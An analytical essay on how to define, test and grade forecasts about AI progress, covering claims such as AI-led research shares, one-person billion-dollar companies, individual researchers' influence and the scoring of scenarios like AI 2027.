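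Any share of "work" also depends on the unit of measurement, such as tasks or hours. If a laboratory has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 that take an hour each, while the other 74 take eight hours each, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the working time. If the AI-led tasks are the longer ones, AI's share of the time could be far above 26%.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models did the rating. These models may be generous to Claude, but the low February figure suggests that a constant bias can't account for most of the rise, provided that the same raters applied the same standard to both months. If they had wrongly labelled, say, a tenth of ordinary work as led by Claude, the February figure would have been at least about 10%. A bias that grew over the period could still account for most of the rise. As Claude takes on longer tasks, its records might look more independent to a rater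 even where people made the important decisions.

People inside Anthropic could test this by grading a sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings. An outside evaluator would need access to the same sample, and publishing it would reveal the company's research.

The 26% describes work already done, so nobody could have used it to rescue a forecast about August. But people can now forecast the next figures, for example that Claude will lead half of Anthropic's research by August 2027. Such a forecast is useful only to the extent that the definition stays stable. If Anthropic replaces the rating model with a newer one before then, it could have both models grade the same old sample. If the old model's ratings give 26% and the new model's give 35%, nine points of any later increase may come from the change of model.

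### The one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024 Altman predicted a "one-person billion-dollar company", which he said would have been unimaginable without AI. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* quotes him as adding "and now it will happen", but he gave no date in that sentence.

At an Anthropic event in May 2025, somebody asked Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear, and he answered "2026". Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company* reports this answer but opens by saying that he expected the company "as early as 2026", which would make 2026 the earliest date instead of the deadline.

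Neither man defined a billion-dollar company or said who counts as staff. In 2026 the New York Times profiled Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs through online consultations. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* quotes the main facts. Matthew Gallagher started the company from his house in Los Angeles, using AI to write its software and website, make its advertisements and answer customers. He outsourced what he couldn't do himself. In 2025, its first full year, Medvi had sales of $401 million. Gallagher then hired his younger brother as his only employee, and they were on track for sales of $1.8 billion in 2026.

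The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, accepted this as fulfilling Altman's prediction. He admitted that Altman might have said "one person", but joked that "if the two are closely genetically related still I will count this".

The number of people is the smaller difficulty. Gallagher and his brother are two people, so Medvi doesn't fit Altman's phrase. If a founder doesn't count as an employee, Medvi has exactly one employee, which fits the question Amodei answered. But Benzinga described Amodei as forecasting a company "staffed by exactly one human", and Medvi doesn't fit that description.

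Whether to count outsourced work matters more. Another business's staff prepare the drugs Medvi sells. According to Forrester, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Medvi for labelling itself as the compounder, the business that prepares the drug, when it wasn't. If those staff count, Medvi isn't close to being a one-person company, and probably no company that sells physical goods could be. Leaving them out would let a founder shrink any company on paper by replacing employees with contractors. People did that long before AI, so a forecast based only on payroll leaves out the part of Altman's claim that was about AI.

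The term "billion-dollar" also needs a definition. In business news, a "billion-dollar company" usually means one that investors value at a billion, and Benzinga called Amodei's claim a forecast of a "one-person unicorn", where "unicorn" is the usual name for a startup with such a valuation. The Medvi figure is instead for sales, which the company had not yet made. The value of a company with $1.8 billion in sales depends largely on its profits. At a price of ten times yearly profit, it is worth $900 million if it keeps 5% of sales as profit and $2.7 billion if it keeps 15%.

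A one-person company without outside investors may never receive a valuation, because nobody buys a share in it. Settling the forecast would then require another test, such as a year of audited profits above a fixed amount. The forecasters didn't choose sales as the measure, though sales would be a defensible substitute.

Medvi may best fit the description of a one-person billion-dollar company in 2025, when Gallagher seems to have run it without employees for most or all of the year. Its sales were $401 million, and a fast-growing company with sales of that size can be worth more than a billion dollars, though no published valuation shows that Medvi was. If it was, it fulfilled Altman's prediction as worded, provided contractors don't count, and Amodei's a year early.

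Forrester rejected the case for other reasons. It cited reports of fake doctor profiles and AI-generated before-and-after pictures in Medvi's advertising, and the FDA's letter, which it thought could threaten the company's business model or its licence. These are good reasons not to admire or copy the company, but neither prediction required it to be honest. The allegations affect the outcome only indirectly, because a buyer would pay less for a business that regulators might stop, and deceptive advertising might account for sales that the story credited to efficient use of AI.

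As of early October 2026, the question is still open. The year in Amodei's forecast has almost three months left, and Medvi can't report full-year sales until it ends. Even if sales reach $1.8 billion, the people who rejected the case because of the brother, the contractors or the missing valuation will have no reason to change their minds.

### Clarifying a term or rescuing a forecast

Forecasters can't define every word in advance, so it would be unfair to forbid them to clarify their terms later. Pachocki's remark in March about tasks of a few days was a legitimate clarification because he made it six months before the deadline and it fits the ordinary idea of an intern. It also ruled out systems that could manage only short tasks, so OpenAI could still have failed to meet the forecast.

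By contrast, when Amodei narrowed his forecast about code to "many teams" at Anthropic after the deadline, he was redefining it to rescue it.

Timing is the easiest sign to check, but a late explanation isn't always an attempt to rescue the forecast. If a forecaster explains afterwards that a term was meant strictly, and the forecast fails as a result, nobody will suspect a trick. If a private note from before the outcome contains the same definition, the late publication hardly matters. An explanation is suspicious when it comes late, helps the person who gives it, and would have surprised the original audience.

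"Under human direction" is a borderline case. It came with the announcement of success and made success easier to claim. But Pachocki had said in March that people would set the goals, so listeners couldn't reasonably have expected an intern that set its own. If direction means choosing tasks and judging results, OpenAI only wrote down what he had already said. If it also covers repeated corrections during the work, OpenAI relaxed the standard of working "autonomously" he had described in the spring. The company could clear this up by publishing how often its agents finish tasks of a few days without any correction.

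Critics can also redefine terms, to protect a prediction that a forecast will fail. A critic might agree in March that a research intern does tasks that take a few days, then demand in September that it also make discoveries. Another might read about Medvi's advertising and only then decide that the one-person company had to be admirable.

If Altman had used the later definition in October 2025, he would have said that OpenAI might soon have a system for well-defined tasks, some of them a few days long, and that users would have to correct it in over half of its successes on tasks of four to eight hours. That would still have been news, but it would have sounded much more modest than an "intern-level AI research assistant", and OpenAI gained roughly that difference by using the vague term.

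### What to define before 2028

OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and its description has already changed. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, understood it as a system that conducts original research from start to finish. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. These points are still open:

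| What to define | Why it is unclear now |
|---|---|
| The field | Heaven's list in March ran from mathematics and biology to business and policy, while OpenAI's September wording covers AI research |
| The task | Kahn expects a system that can set its own research questions, which OpenAI's wording doesn't require |
| The difficulty | Heaven reports that it should handle problems too large or complex for people, but OpenAI has named no such problem |
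| The success rate | One impressive result and success in most attempts would both fit |
| The date | "By March 2028" could mean the first or the last day of the month |
| The judge | OpenAI graded its own intern |

Human help will be the hardest of these to define, because OpenAI has a good reason to keep people involved even if the system doesn't need them. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that the main challenge in automating AI research is keeping people part of the improvement process. In 2028 an observer may therefore see people supervising every project but be unable to tell whether they are fixing the system's mistakes or only guarding against danger. A definition could count technical corrections as help and exclude safety approvals. OpenAI would have to record both, starting well before the deadline.

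In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. People can score these probabilities once they know what "by 2027" means. The first deadline is less than three months away if it means before 2027 begins, and a year later if it means by the end of 2027.

"Successor" could mean a new frontier model or any model better than the one that made it. The weaker meaning may be very easy to satisfy. The host of Pachocki's podcast mentioned a video in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed AI models improving some of his own, much simpler models. If small models count, this example falls short only because a person set up the work.

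"No human involvement" can't be taken literally, because people will have built the chips and the data centre and paid for the electricity. Clark's forecast needs to define which involvement counts. It could rule out human decisions about data, design or training from the instruction to build a successor until the new model is ready for testing. Clark also needs to specify whether a system must actually build a successor this way or only be able to. If AI companies follow Pachocki's advice and keep people in the process, no successor may have been built without them by the end of 2028, even if the systems could have managed alone. The forecast would then be wrong if it requires a system to have built one. If it requires only the ability, nobody could judge it unless a company had let a system try.

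## Testing claims about how much individual researchers matter

Clark's forecast about AI successors needs a test that may never be run, and claims about how much one person matters always have the same problem. For example, "The model would have come a year later without her" compares what happened with what would have happened in her absence, which nobody can observe. The difference between the two is her counterfactual contribution.

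Nobody can directly measure how much an individual researcher matters, but analysts can sometimes estimate it for a group of researchers by looking at what happened when some of them were suddenly absent. They first have to define what they mean by influence.

### More influence and less of it

In the thread under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Paul Christiano said he expected that after 2022 the influence of individual AI researchers would grow in absolute terms but continue to shrink in relative terms. Suppose a team of 10 produces 100 units of progress a year, and some years later a team of 300 produces 9,000.

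| | Earlier team | Later team |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 300 |
| Units of progress | 100 | 9,000 |
| Average per person | 10 | 30 |
| Average share | 10% | 0.33% |

People can cite the 30 units to argue that individuals matter more than they used to, or the 0.33% to argue that individuals matter less. Both positions are right, and no further facts about the two teams would settle the disagreement.

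The relative half of Christiano's forecast is much less likely to fail than the absolute half. The average share is one divided by the headcount, so it shrinks whenever the team grows, regardless of what the team produces. Christiano separately expected teams to keep growing, so if "relative" means the average share, he made the same prediction twice. The absolute half can fail even if the team grows, because it requires output to grow faster than headcount. If the 300 people had produced only 2,000 units, each would have averaged 6.7, less than before.

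An average also doesn't show how unequal the contributions are. If one research director accounts for 15% of the later team's progress, or 1,350 units, that is a larger share than the average member of the earlier team had. The top researcher's relative influence may then have grown while almost everybody else's fell sharply. Christiano didn't say whether he meant typical researchers or the most influential ones.

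### What each measure leaves out

People use at least five measures of a researcher's contribution, and these can rank the same people differently.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authorship | Who took part | How much each person did |
| Pay | What an employer thinks a person is worth to the company | Benefits to other companies, and harm to them |
| Effect of removal | What the project would lose without the person | Credit for work that somebody else could also have done |
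| Delay | How long the world would have waited for the result | How much it matters to have the result early |
| Shapley value | One way to divide the credit among everybody | What would happen if somebody left |

A researcher's pay can be a poor measure of how much she advances the field, even though companies have good reasons to get it right. If she leaves one AI company for another, the new employer benefits both from her work and from her old employer's loss, so it might pay her very well even if the field as a whole advances no faster. Pay can also be too low, since a researcher who publishes an idea that every company uses gets a salary from only one of them.

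The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953. If people join a project one at a time, each person's credit is the amount by which the project's value rises when they arrive. A person's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose Ada and Ben could each find the same idea, worth 100, on their own. Whoever arrives first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. But removing either one would not reduce the total, because the other would still find the idea.

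Now suppose that the idea takes both of them. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each still has a Shapley value of 50, but removing either one now lowers the total by 100. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a prize because the shares always add up to the total, but it can be the same for someone essential to a project and someone whose removal would change nothing.

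The effects of removing each person don't always add up to the value of what they produced together. If an idea is worth 100 and either of two people could find it alone, removing one of them loses nothing, so the two effects add up to zero. If it takes both people to find the idea, removing either one loses the full 100, so the effects add up to 200. Several people can therefore each say truthfully that a project would have failed without them.

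It is hard to weigh individuals against groups because the same discovery can support both sides. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that intellectual progress typically comes from diverse groups instead of single brilliant researchers. One of its examples is the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. If the discovery needed both the data and the model-building, a group made it, but the people who supplied each part were also indispensable.

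Even calling a researcher "indispensable" usually means only that the discovery would have come later without them. Linus Pauling was also looking for the structure of DNA, so it might have been found soon even without Watson and Crick. If two researchers, Ada and Ben, are looking for the same idea, Ben would find it six months after Ada, and the idea is worth 10 units a month, then we would lose 60 units without Ada.

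Calculating removal effects for a real team means guessing, for each member, what the team would have achieved without that person. Calculating Shapley values is much harder, because for a team of 30 it would require knowing what each of more than a billion possible groups of members would have achieved.

### When leading scientists die

A resignation is poor evidence of what a person contributed, because people often leave when a project is already in trouble. Sudden deaths usually have nothing to do with how the research is going, so economists treat them as natural experiments, meaning events that remove people almost as randomly as an experimenter would.

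In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States by their funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still active in research. The economists followed 5,267 of their coauthors and compared them with similar coauthors of stars who lived. After a star's death, the coauthors' output of articles, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5% to 8% and showed no sign of recovering. The stars had 47 coauthors each on average. If those coauthors were about equally productive, the drop equaled the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

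The average coauthor had last published with the star about nine years before the death, so the deaths did more than break up teams. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on similar topics to the star, but it didn't fall more when the star had recently sat on the panels that award research grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, but did not rule out every kind of favour a star might do for them.

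Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later studied whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* and got a different result. They compared 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose stars lived, excluding the stars' own articles. The sample covered 452 deaths, some after long illnesses.

| Who wrote the articles | Change after the star's death |
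|---|---|
| The star's former coauthors | −20.7% |
| Everybody else | +8.6% |
| Total | +5.2% |

The total could rise because former coauthors had written only about 11% of the articles. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about −1% to +11%, but there is little sign that the subfields shrank. Many of the new authors came from other fields, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

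So a leading scientist can be very valuable to colleagues without increasing the total amount of work in the subfield. A forecast that a star's death "will set research back" could be right about the coauthors but wrong about the subfield. The results don't show that the stars were dispensable, because the counts exclude what the stars would have written themselves. They also can't show whether the newcomers took a better direction than the star would have.

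### When national leaders die

Many claims about individuals concern the people who run AI companies, which are large organisations. The closest evidence comes from countries. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, because a bad economy may provoke them. They compared economic growth in the years before and after each death.

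Economic growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than it normally did, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially where no parties or legislatures constrained the leader, but not in democracies.

Their model also explains when such a test will miss a real effect. If leader quality has a standard deviation of one, the variance of the change in growth is

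2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ).

Here σ is the random variation in yearly growth, T is the number of years on each side of the death, θ is the effect of leader quality on growth, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero and only the first term remains. But the second term also disappears when ρ is one, however large θ is. A leader could have a large effect on growth, and the test would not detect it if the successor was just as good or bad. The same applies to a research director whose deputy would have made the same choices.

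We can't learn much from one death about how leaders affect economic growth. Suppose growth varies randomly by 5 percentage points from year to year, and we compare average growth in the five years before and after a leader's death. Chance alone would produce a typical change of 3.2 points. If leaders have the effect that Jones and Olken found, and successive leaders are unrelated, the typical change rises only to 3.8 points, so a single change of 4 points wouldn't show whether the leader had any effect.

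Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify which leaders had mattered. Of about 650 leaders with at least three years in office, only about 45 had an effect they could distinguish from zero. The average growth rate during a leader's time in office was "virtually useless" as a measure of that leader's effect, and did worse than assuming that every leader's effect was zero. Their best method shrinks the average by a factor of six, so if a country grew three percentage points faster than normal under a president, the estimate of the president's effect is roughly half a percentage point.

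Leaders in autocracies also didn't dominate the list, although they seemed to vary more in quality. Growth in autocracies is so erratic that it hides the leaders' effects. Someone can therefore consistently believe that leaders matter and doubt almost every claim that a particular leader did.

### Would somebody else have found it?

When two people make the same discovery independently, the world would have lost little without one of them. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the list as imprecise about what made two discoveries the same. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples in 1961.

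Long lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how common they are unless somebody also counts the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to do this. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives his rough estimates as 2% to 3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and about 8% for inventions that somebody reinvents within ten years. Patent interference cases, in which two applicants claim the same invention, give a far lower rate of about 0.02% a year, or 0.2% over ten years, but they leave out everybody who gave up after learning that a rival had filed first.

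Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that turn out to be big and less common for others. If he is right, the famous breakthroughs people cite to show how much a genius mattered are the ones someone else was most likely to have made.

The estimates may be too low, because researchers usually stop working on a problem once somebody publishes the answer. According to the historian Brooke, Merton argued that most discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too. That is plausible, but no evidence could refute it in this form, because a second discoverer would confirm it and the absence of one could be put down to the first having published already. With a time limit, such as "somebody else would have found it within two years", the claim could be shown to be wrong in cases where a discovery was lost or ignored and nobody repeated it for decades.

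*Measure for Measure* points out that independent researchers also share a lot of background knowledge. Edison and Swan could have replaced each other, but perhaps neither could have replaced the earlier scientists whose work on electricity they both used.

People can easily mistake imitation for independent discovery in AI. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests after about four months, but it already knew that such a model was possible. The delay therefore shows how fast a competitor could follow, not how long the world would have waited if nobody at OpenAI had built one.

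### What carries over to AI laboratories

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences like particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams do most of the work. Training frontier AI models looks more like particle physics than like the small biology subfields they studied. After a star biologist died, a newcomer could start publishing on the topic with a grant, whereas someone new to frontier AI who has an idea for a model needs a company to provide the chips. Outsiders may therefore be slower to take up the work of a leading AI researcher who is gone, although colleagues inside the company might do so instead.

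People who follow AI research disagree about what limits its progress. Some think the limit is the judgment of the senior researchers who choose which ideas to try on a large scale. Others put more weight on fast engineering or the supply of chips. If chips are the limit, one more engineer adds little, but the person who decides how to use the chips might matter a great deal.

If companies resemble the countries in Jones and Olken's study, individual researchers would have the most influence where nobody can overrule them. The analogy is imperfect, because a company's board can dismiss a research director and competitors can copy what works. There are also too few frontier laboratories to repeat the study with them.

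### Nine people out of thirty

Oliver Habryka guessed that nine well-chosen people could have progressed 80% as fast as all 30 at OpenAI, based on his impression that contributions there were very heavy-tailed. If contributions add up, the nine would account on average for 8.9% of the progress each, and the other 21 for just under 1% each.

But the guess could be true even if all 30 were equally good. A team's speed often grows more slowly than its headcount, because people wait for the same computers or spend their time in meetings. If speed rises with headcount to the power of 0.185, any nine of 30 equally good people would work at 0.3^0.185, or 80%, of the full team's speed. If speed rises with the square root of headcount, nine average people would reach only 55%, and reaching 80% would take an unusually good nine. The guess is evidence for heavy tails only if a random nine would have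 done much worse.

Habryka guessed how much OpenAI could have done with only the nine. We can't infer from that guess what OpenAI would have lost if the nine had left, because the remaining 21 might also have managed 80%.

Choosing the nine is another difficulty. There are about 14 million ways to pick nine people out of 30, and in hindsight it's easy to pick the ones whose ideas worked. Habryka imagined someone poaching them from OpenAI, and that person would have to choose before knowing the results.

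The closest thing to a test of these claims is a case where researchers actually left. Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* reports that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the paper on LLaMA, Meta's first well-known language model, had left the company by 2025. Some of them started Mistral AI in Paris. These founders chose to leave, soon raised more than €100 million, and hired new colleagues, while Meta hired replacements. Comparing the two companies' progress would therefore show how two rebuilt teams performed, which does not directly test Habryka's 80% figure.

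### A couple of hundred people

Blaze Media also quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. This could be correct as a rough headcount, but the article goes further and concludes that these people will determine the direction of AI.

A small number of experts doesn't imply that each one matters much. Suppose 200 people have the skill and a company needs any 20 of them. Losing all 200 would stop frontier work until others learned to do it, but losing one would hardly matter. The experts would be in the same position as Ada and Ben when either could find the idea. The delay from losing experts also depends on how quickly others can learn the skill. Many of the people behind GPT-3 were fairly new to machine learning, as Habryka pointed out, though the job has become harder since.

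To refute Rao's claim, somebody would have to train a cutting-edge model without any of the couple of hundred people. DeepSeek seems a good candidate, since the article says that Americans failed to see Chinese AI coming. But the article treats DeepSeek as further evidence that brilliant people matter more than chips. If DeepSeek's researchers were counted among the couple of hundred only after their model succeeded, anyone else who succeeds can be added the same way, and no result could refute the claim.

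Someone could test the claim that only certain people can build a leading AI model by making a fixed list of everyone who had held a senior technical role on one of the ten best models by the end of 2026. If a company that employed none of them then built a top-ten model by the end of 2028, the claim would be wrong. If no company did, the claim would stand, though perhaps only because no such team had enough chips.

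The article also claims that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, might not have appeared in 2017 without Ashish Vaswani and his coauthors. This is a very weak claim about delay, since it would be true even if somebody else had published the design in January 2018. Claiming that nobody else would have found it before 2022 would give them far more credit and require far more evidence.

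### Meta's star hires

In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory and recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Axios described as its first AI model under Wang.

Many people will judge the hiring by how good Meta's models become. But each result has more than one explanation.

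| What happens | Why it might be due to the hires | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta catches up with the leaders | They brought better ideas and judgment | More chips, published methods, or the work of existing staff |
| Meta stays behind | They made little difference | Meta would have been even further behind without them |
| Their former employers slow down | The companies lost people they needed | Safety pauses, or harder technical problems |
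| Their former employers don't slow down | They were replaceable | The companies might have sped up if they had stayed |

Meta's results can still refute strong claims. If its models stay behind, star researchers do not guarantee a leading model. Catching up would disprove the claim that the company could never recover, and would show that its combination of money, chips and people was enough. Neither result would show how much the people contributed, because Meta was also spending heavily on data centres.

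One company's results are weak evidence of whether hiring star researchers helps it catch up. Suppose that hiring stars cuts a company's lag behind the leader by two months on average, and that other factors move the lag up or down with a standard deviation of four months. If Meta's lag then falls by exactly two months, the odds that the hires had this effect rather than none improve by a factor of only 1.13. Improving the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 24 independent companies with the same average result, but there aren't 24 frontier AI companies, let alone 24 that have hired stars on this scale.

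Comparing Meta with the companies it hired from can also overstate how much the researchers' move advanced AI. If the move adds one month of progress at Meta and sets OpenAI back by one month, the gap between them narrows by two months, even though the field as a whole is no further ahead.

It may also be too early to judge. In the study of sudden deaths, the fall in coauthors' output became statistically clear only after three or four years, partly because it took time to use up the star's last ideas. AI research moves faster than biology, but a model that Meta released within a year of the hiring probably depends heavily on decisions, data and code from before the new researchers arrived.

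## Reaching a verdict: met, failed, partly met or undecidable

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, somebody has to decide whether it came true. A judge can do this in four steps.

1. Find the original wording and date. Summaries often change them, as when Benzinga turned Amodei's "2026" into "as early as 2026".
2. List the admissible readings, going by the words and context at the time.
3. Check each reading against what had happened by the deadline.
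4. Combine the results. If the forecast came true on every reading, it is met, and if it failed on every reading, it has failed. If the readings disagree, report which came true and which failed. If nobody can test any of them, the forecast is undecidable.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor grades Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", which set a deadline of the end of 2025. On a strict reading, AI had to be better than the best person at every intellectual task. The forecast failed on that reading, because the models that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad couldn't solve problem 6 and a few of the school pupils could.

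On a looser reading, AI had to beat any single person across a broad range of tasks, even if specialists still beat it in their own fields. The verdict then depends on which tasks are included, and Musk didn't specify them. Nobody could have matched the best models on exam questions in law, medicine and chemistry in forty languages, but plenty of people could have run a month-long project better. The forecast is therefore undecidable on this reading, though it failed on the strict one. Taylor judged it "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate, which seems about right.

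Context can rule out a reading that the sentence alone would allow. One reader took "frequently" updated models, in *AI 2027*'s section on late 2025, to mean models retrained daily or weekly. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading post, an author replied that this kind of continual learning begins in early 2027 in the scenario, so daily or weekly retraining couldn't have been a prediction for 2025.

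A forecast's possible readings are easier to list fairly before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that forecast a more precise reading in advance, so that people could later judge it true or false, and put the chance of it coming true on that reading at around 6%.

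### The parallel with vague words

Philosophers have a similar method for vague words such as "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but many sharp cutoffs would be reasonable. According to supervaluationism, a theory Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, "he is bald" is true if it is true on every reasonable cutoff, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

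The theory also explains how a judge can decline to choose a verdict without being evasive. "He is either bald or not bald" is true wherever we set the cutoff for baldness, even if he is a borderline case. Similarly, if a forecast came true on one testable reading and failed on the other, "it either came true or failed" is true on both readings, although neither verdict holds on both.

A judge can sometimes reach a verdict without settling what the forecaster meant. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code had not come true by its deadline, either for programmers in general or for Anthropic as a whole, so a judge who accepts only those two readings can call it failed without choosing between them.

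One objection is that the judge still decides which readings are admissible. Adding "some teams at Anthropic" as a reading changes the verdict on Amodei's forecast from failed to split. A forecaster's friends or enemies can change almost any verdict this way, since one easy reading is enough to keep a forecast from failing and one harsh reading is enough to keep it from being met. Supervaluationists have the same problem, because no sharp line separates reasonable cutoffs from unreasonable ones.

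I don't think this objection can be fully answered. But a judge who writes down the list of readings and the reasons for it gives critics something specific to dispute, which a bare verdict of "basically right" doesn't. The judge also shouldn't count the readings as votes. "True on three readings out of four" means very little, because anyone can split one reading into three slightly different ones.

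### The letter of a forecast and its purpose

Sometimes a forecast fails as worded but comes true in the sense its author cared about, or the reverse. *Hurtling through 2026* gave a 20% chance that during 2026 an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results. Several people told the author that the agents still couldn't explain their research well enough to write such a paper.

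The author admitted that this made the result ambiguous, but had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit". If no AI writes such a paper by the end of the year, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 when judged by its wording and 0.64 when judged by its purpose. The author chose the interpretation with the much worse score, which makes the choice easier to trust.

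The AI Futures Project also appealed to the spirit of a prediction, but in its own favour. *AI 2027* described coding agents that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack or Teams and make substantial changes on their own. The project didn't think people were using agents in Slack or Teams especially often, but it counted the prediction as correct in spirit because agents were working more independently. This is probably fair, since few readers would have cared which program people used to give the instructions.

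Judging a forecast by the exact wording of the question protects people who read the question carefully. David Johnston predicted a late date for Metaculus' weak general AI question because it required a single system. If a judge had waived that requirement on the grounds that the question was really about what AI can do, Johnston would have lost points for answering the question as written.

Judging a forecast by its purpose makes more sense when the wording fails in a way nobody intended, such as when a question relies on a website that shuts down a week before the deadline. Casual remarks also have to be judged this way, because their wording is too imprecise to apply literally.

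### Partial credit and annulment

Judges can also give a near miss partial credit. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition, because the event was the wrong size, the wrong company was behind it, or a number came close to a threshold without crossing it.

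| How partials count | All 69 predictions | Predictions from 2024 | Predictions from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Left out | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% | 70% |

The report gives the figures for counting partly met predictions as misses and for giving them half credit, and the other two rows can be calculated from its counts. The choice of rule changes the overall record by up to 19 percentage points. It matters even more for single years, because two of the ten predictions from 2024 were partly met, compared with five of the ten from 2025. Depending on the rule, the 2025 predictions did as well as the 2024 ones or much worse.

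Giving half credit is a convention, and other graders are stricter. Taylor quotes a forecast that by the third quarter of 2025 a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory. DeepSeek had a slightly weaker model by then and a comparable one in the fourth quarter. Taylor graded the forecast "False, but close". Under the State of AI Report's definition, it could have counted as a partial.

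The State of AI Report applies deadlines strictly when it grades its predictions. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 edition graded this as a miss, and the grade stayed, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

These percentages don't show whether the authors are good forecasters. The authors say that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that they could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. A hit rate of 48% is excellent if the events had a 20% chance on average, but poor if they had a 60% chance. The authors don't attach probabilities to their predictions, so readers have to guess how hard each one was.

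Annulment means withdrawing a question because nobody can resolve it fairly, so that no forecaster gains or loses points on it. This is reasonable if, say, a government shutdown stops officials from collecting the figures a question depends on, but it is easy to abuse. If State of AI annulled all its partials, its overall record would rise to 59% (the "left out" row), higher than with half credit, even though every partial failed at least one of its conditions.

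### Grading a scenario by its speed

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions for 2025, it mostly measured how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In February 2026, the group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The authors preferred the averages by category because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than direct measures of what AI can do.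 Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their own scenario look less accurate.

Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either on schedule or well behind, depending on what counts as the prediction. The forecasters' published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model would have predicted without the error. A judge who follows the letter of the forecast would use the graph that readers saw, while one who follows its purpose would use the corrected version. The forecasters reported both figures.

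A single pace also hides which predictions failed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value four months late, in October. The prediction of $18 billion in yearly revenue was slightly too low. The pace is still useful to Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants to know how far to shift the rest of the scenario.

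In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that progress had sped up. The biggest miss was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which showed no rise. The authors thought AI had clearly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

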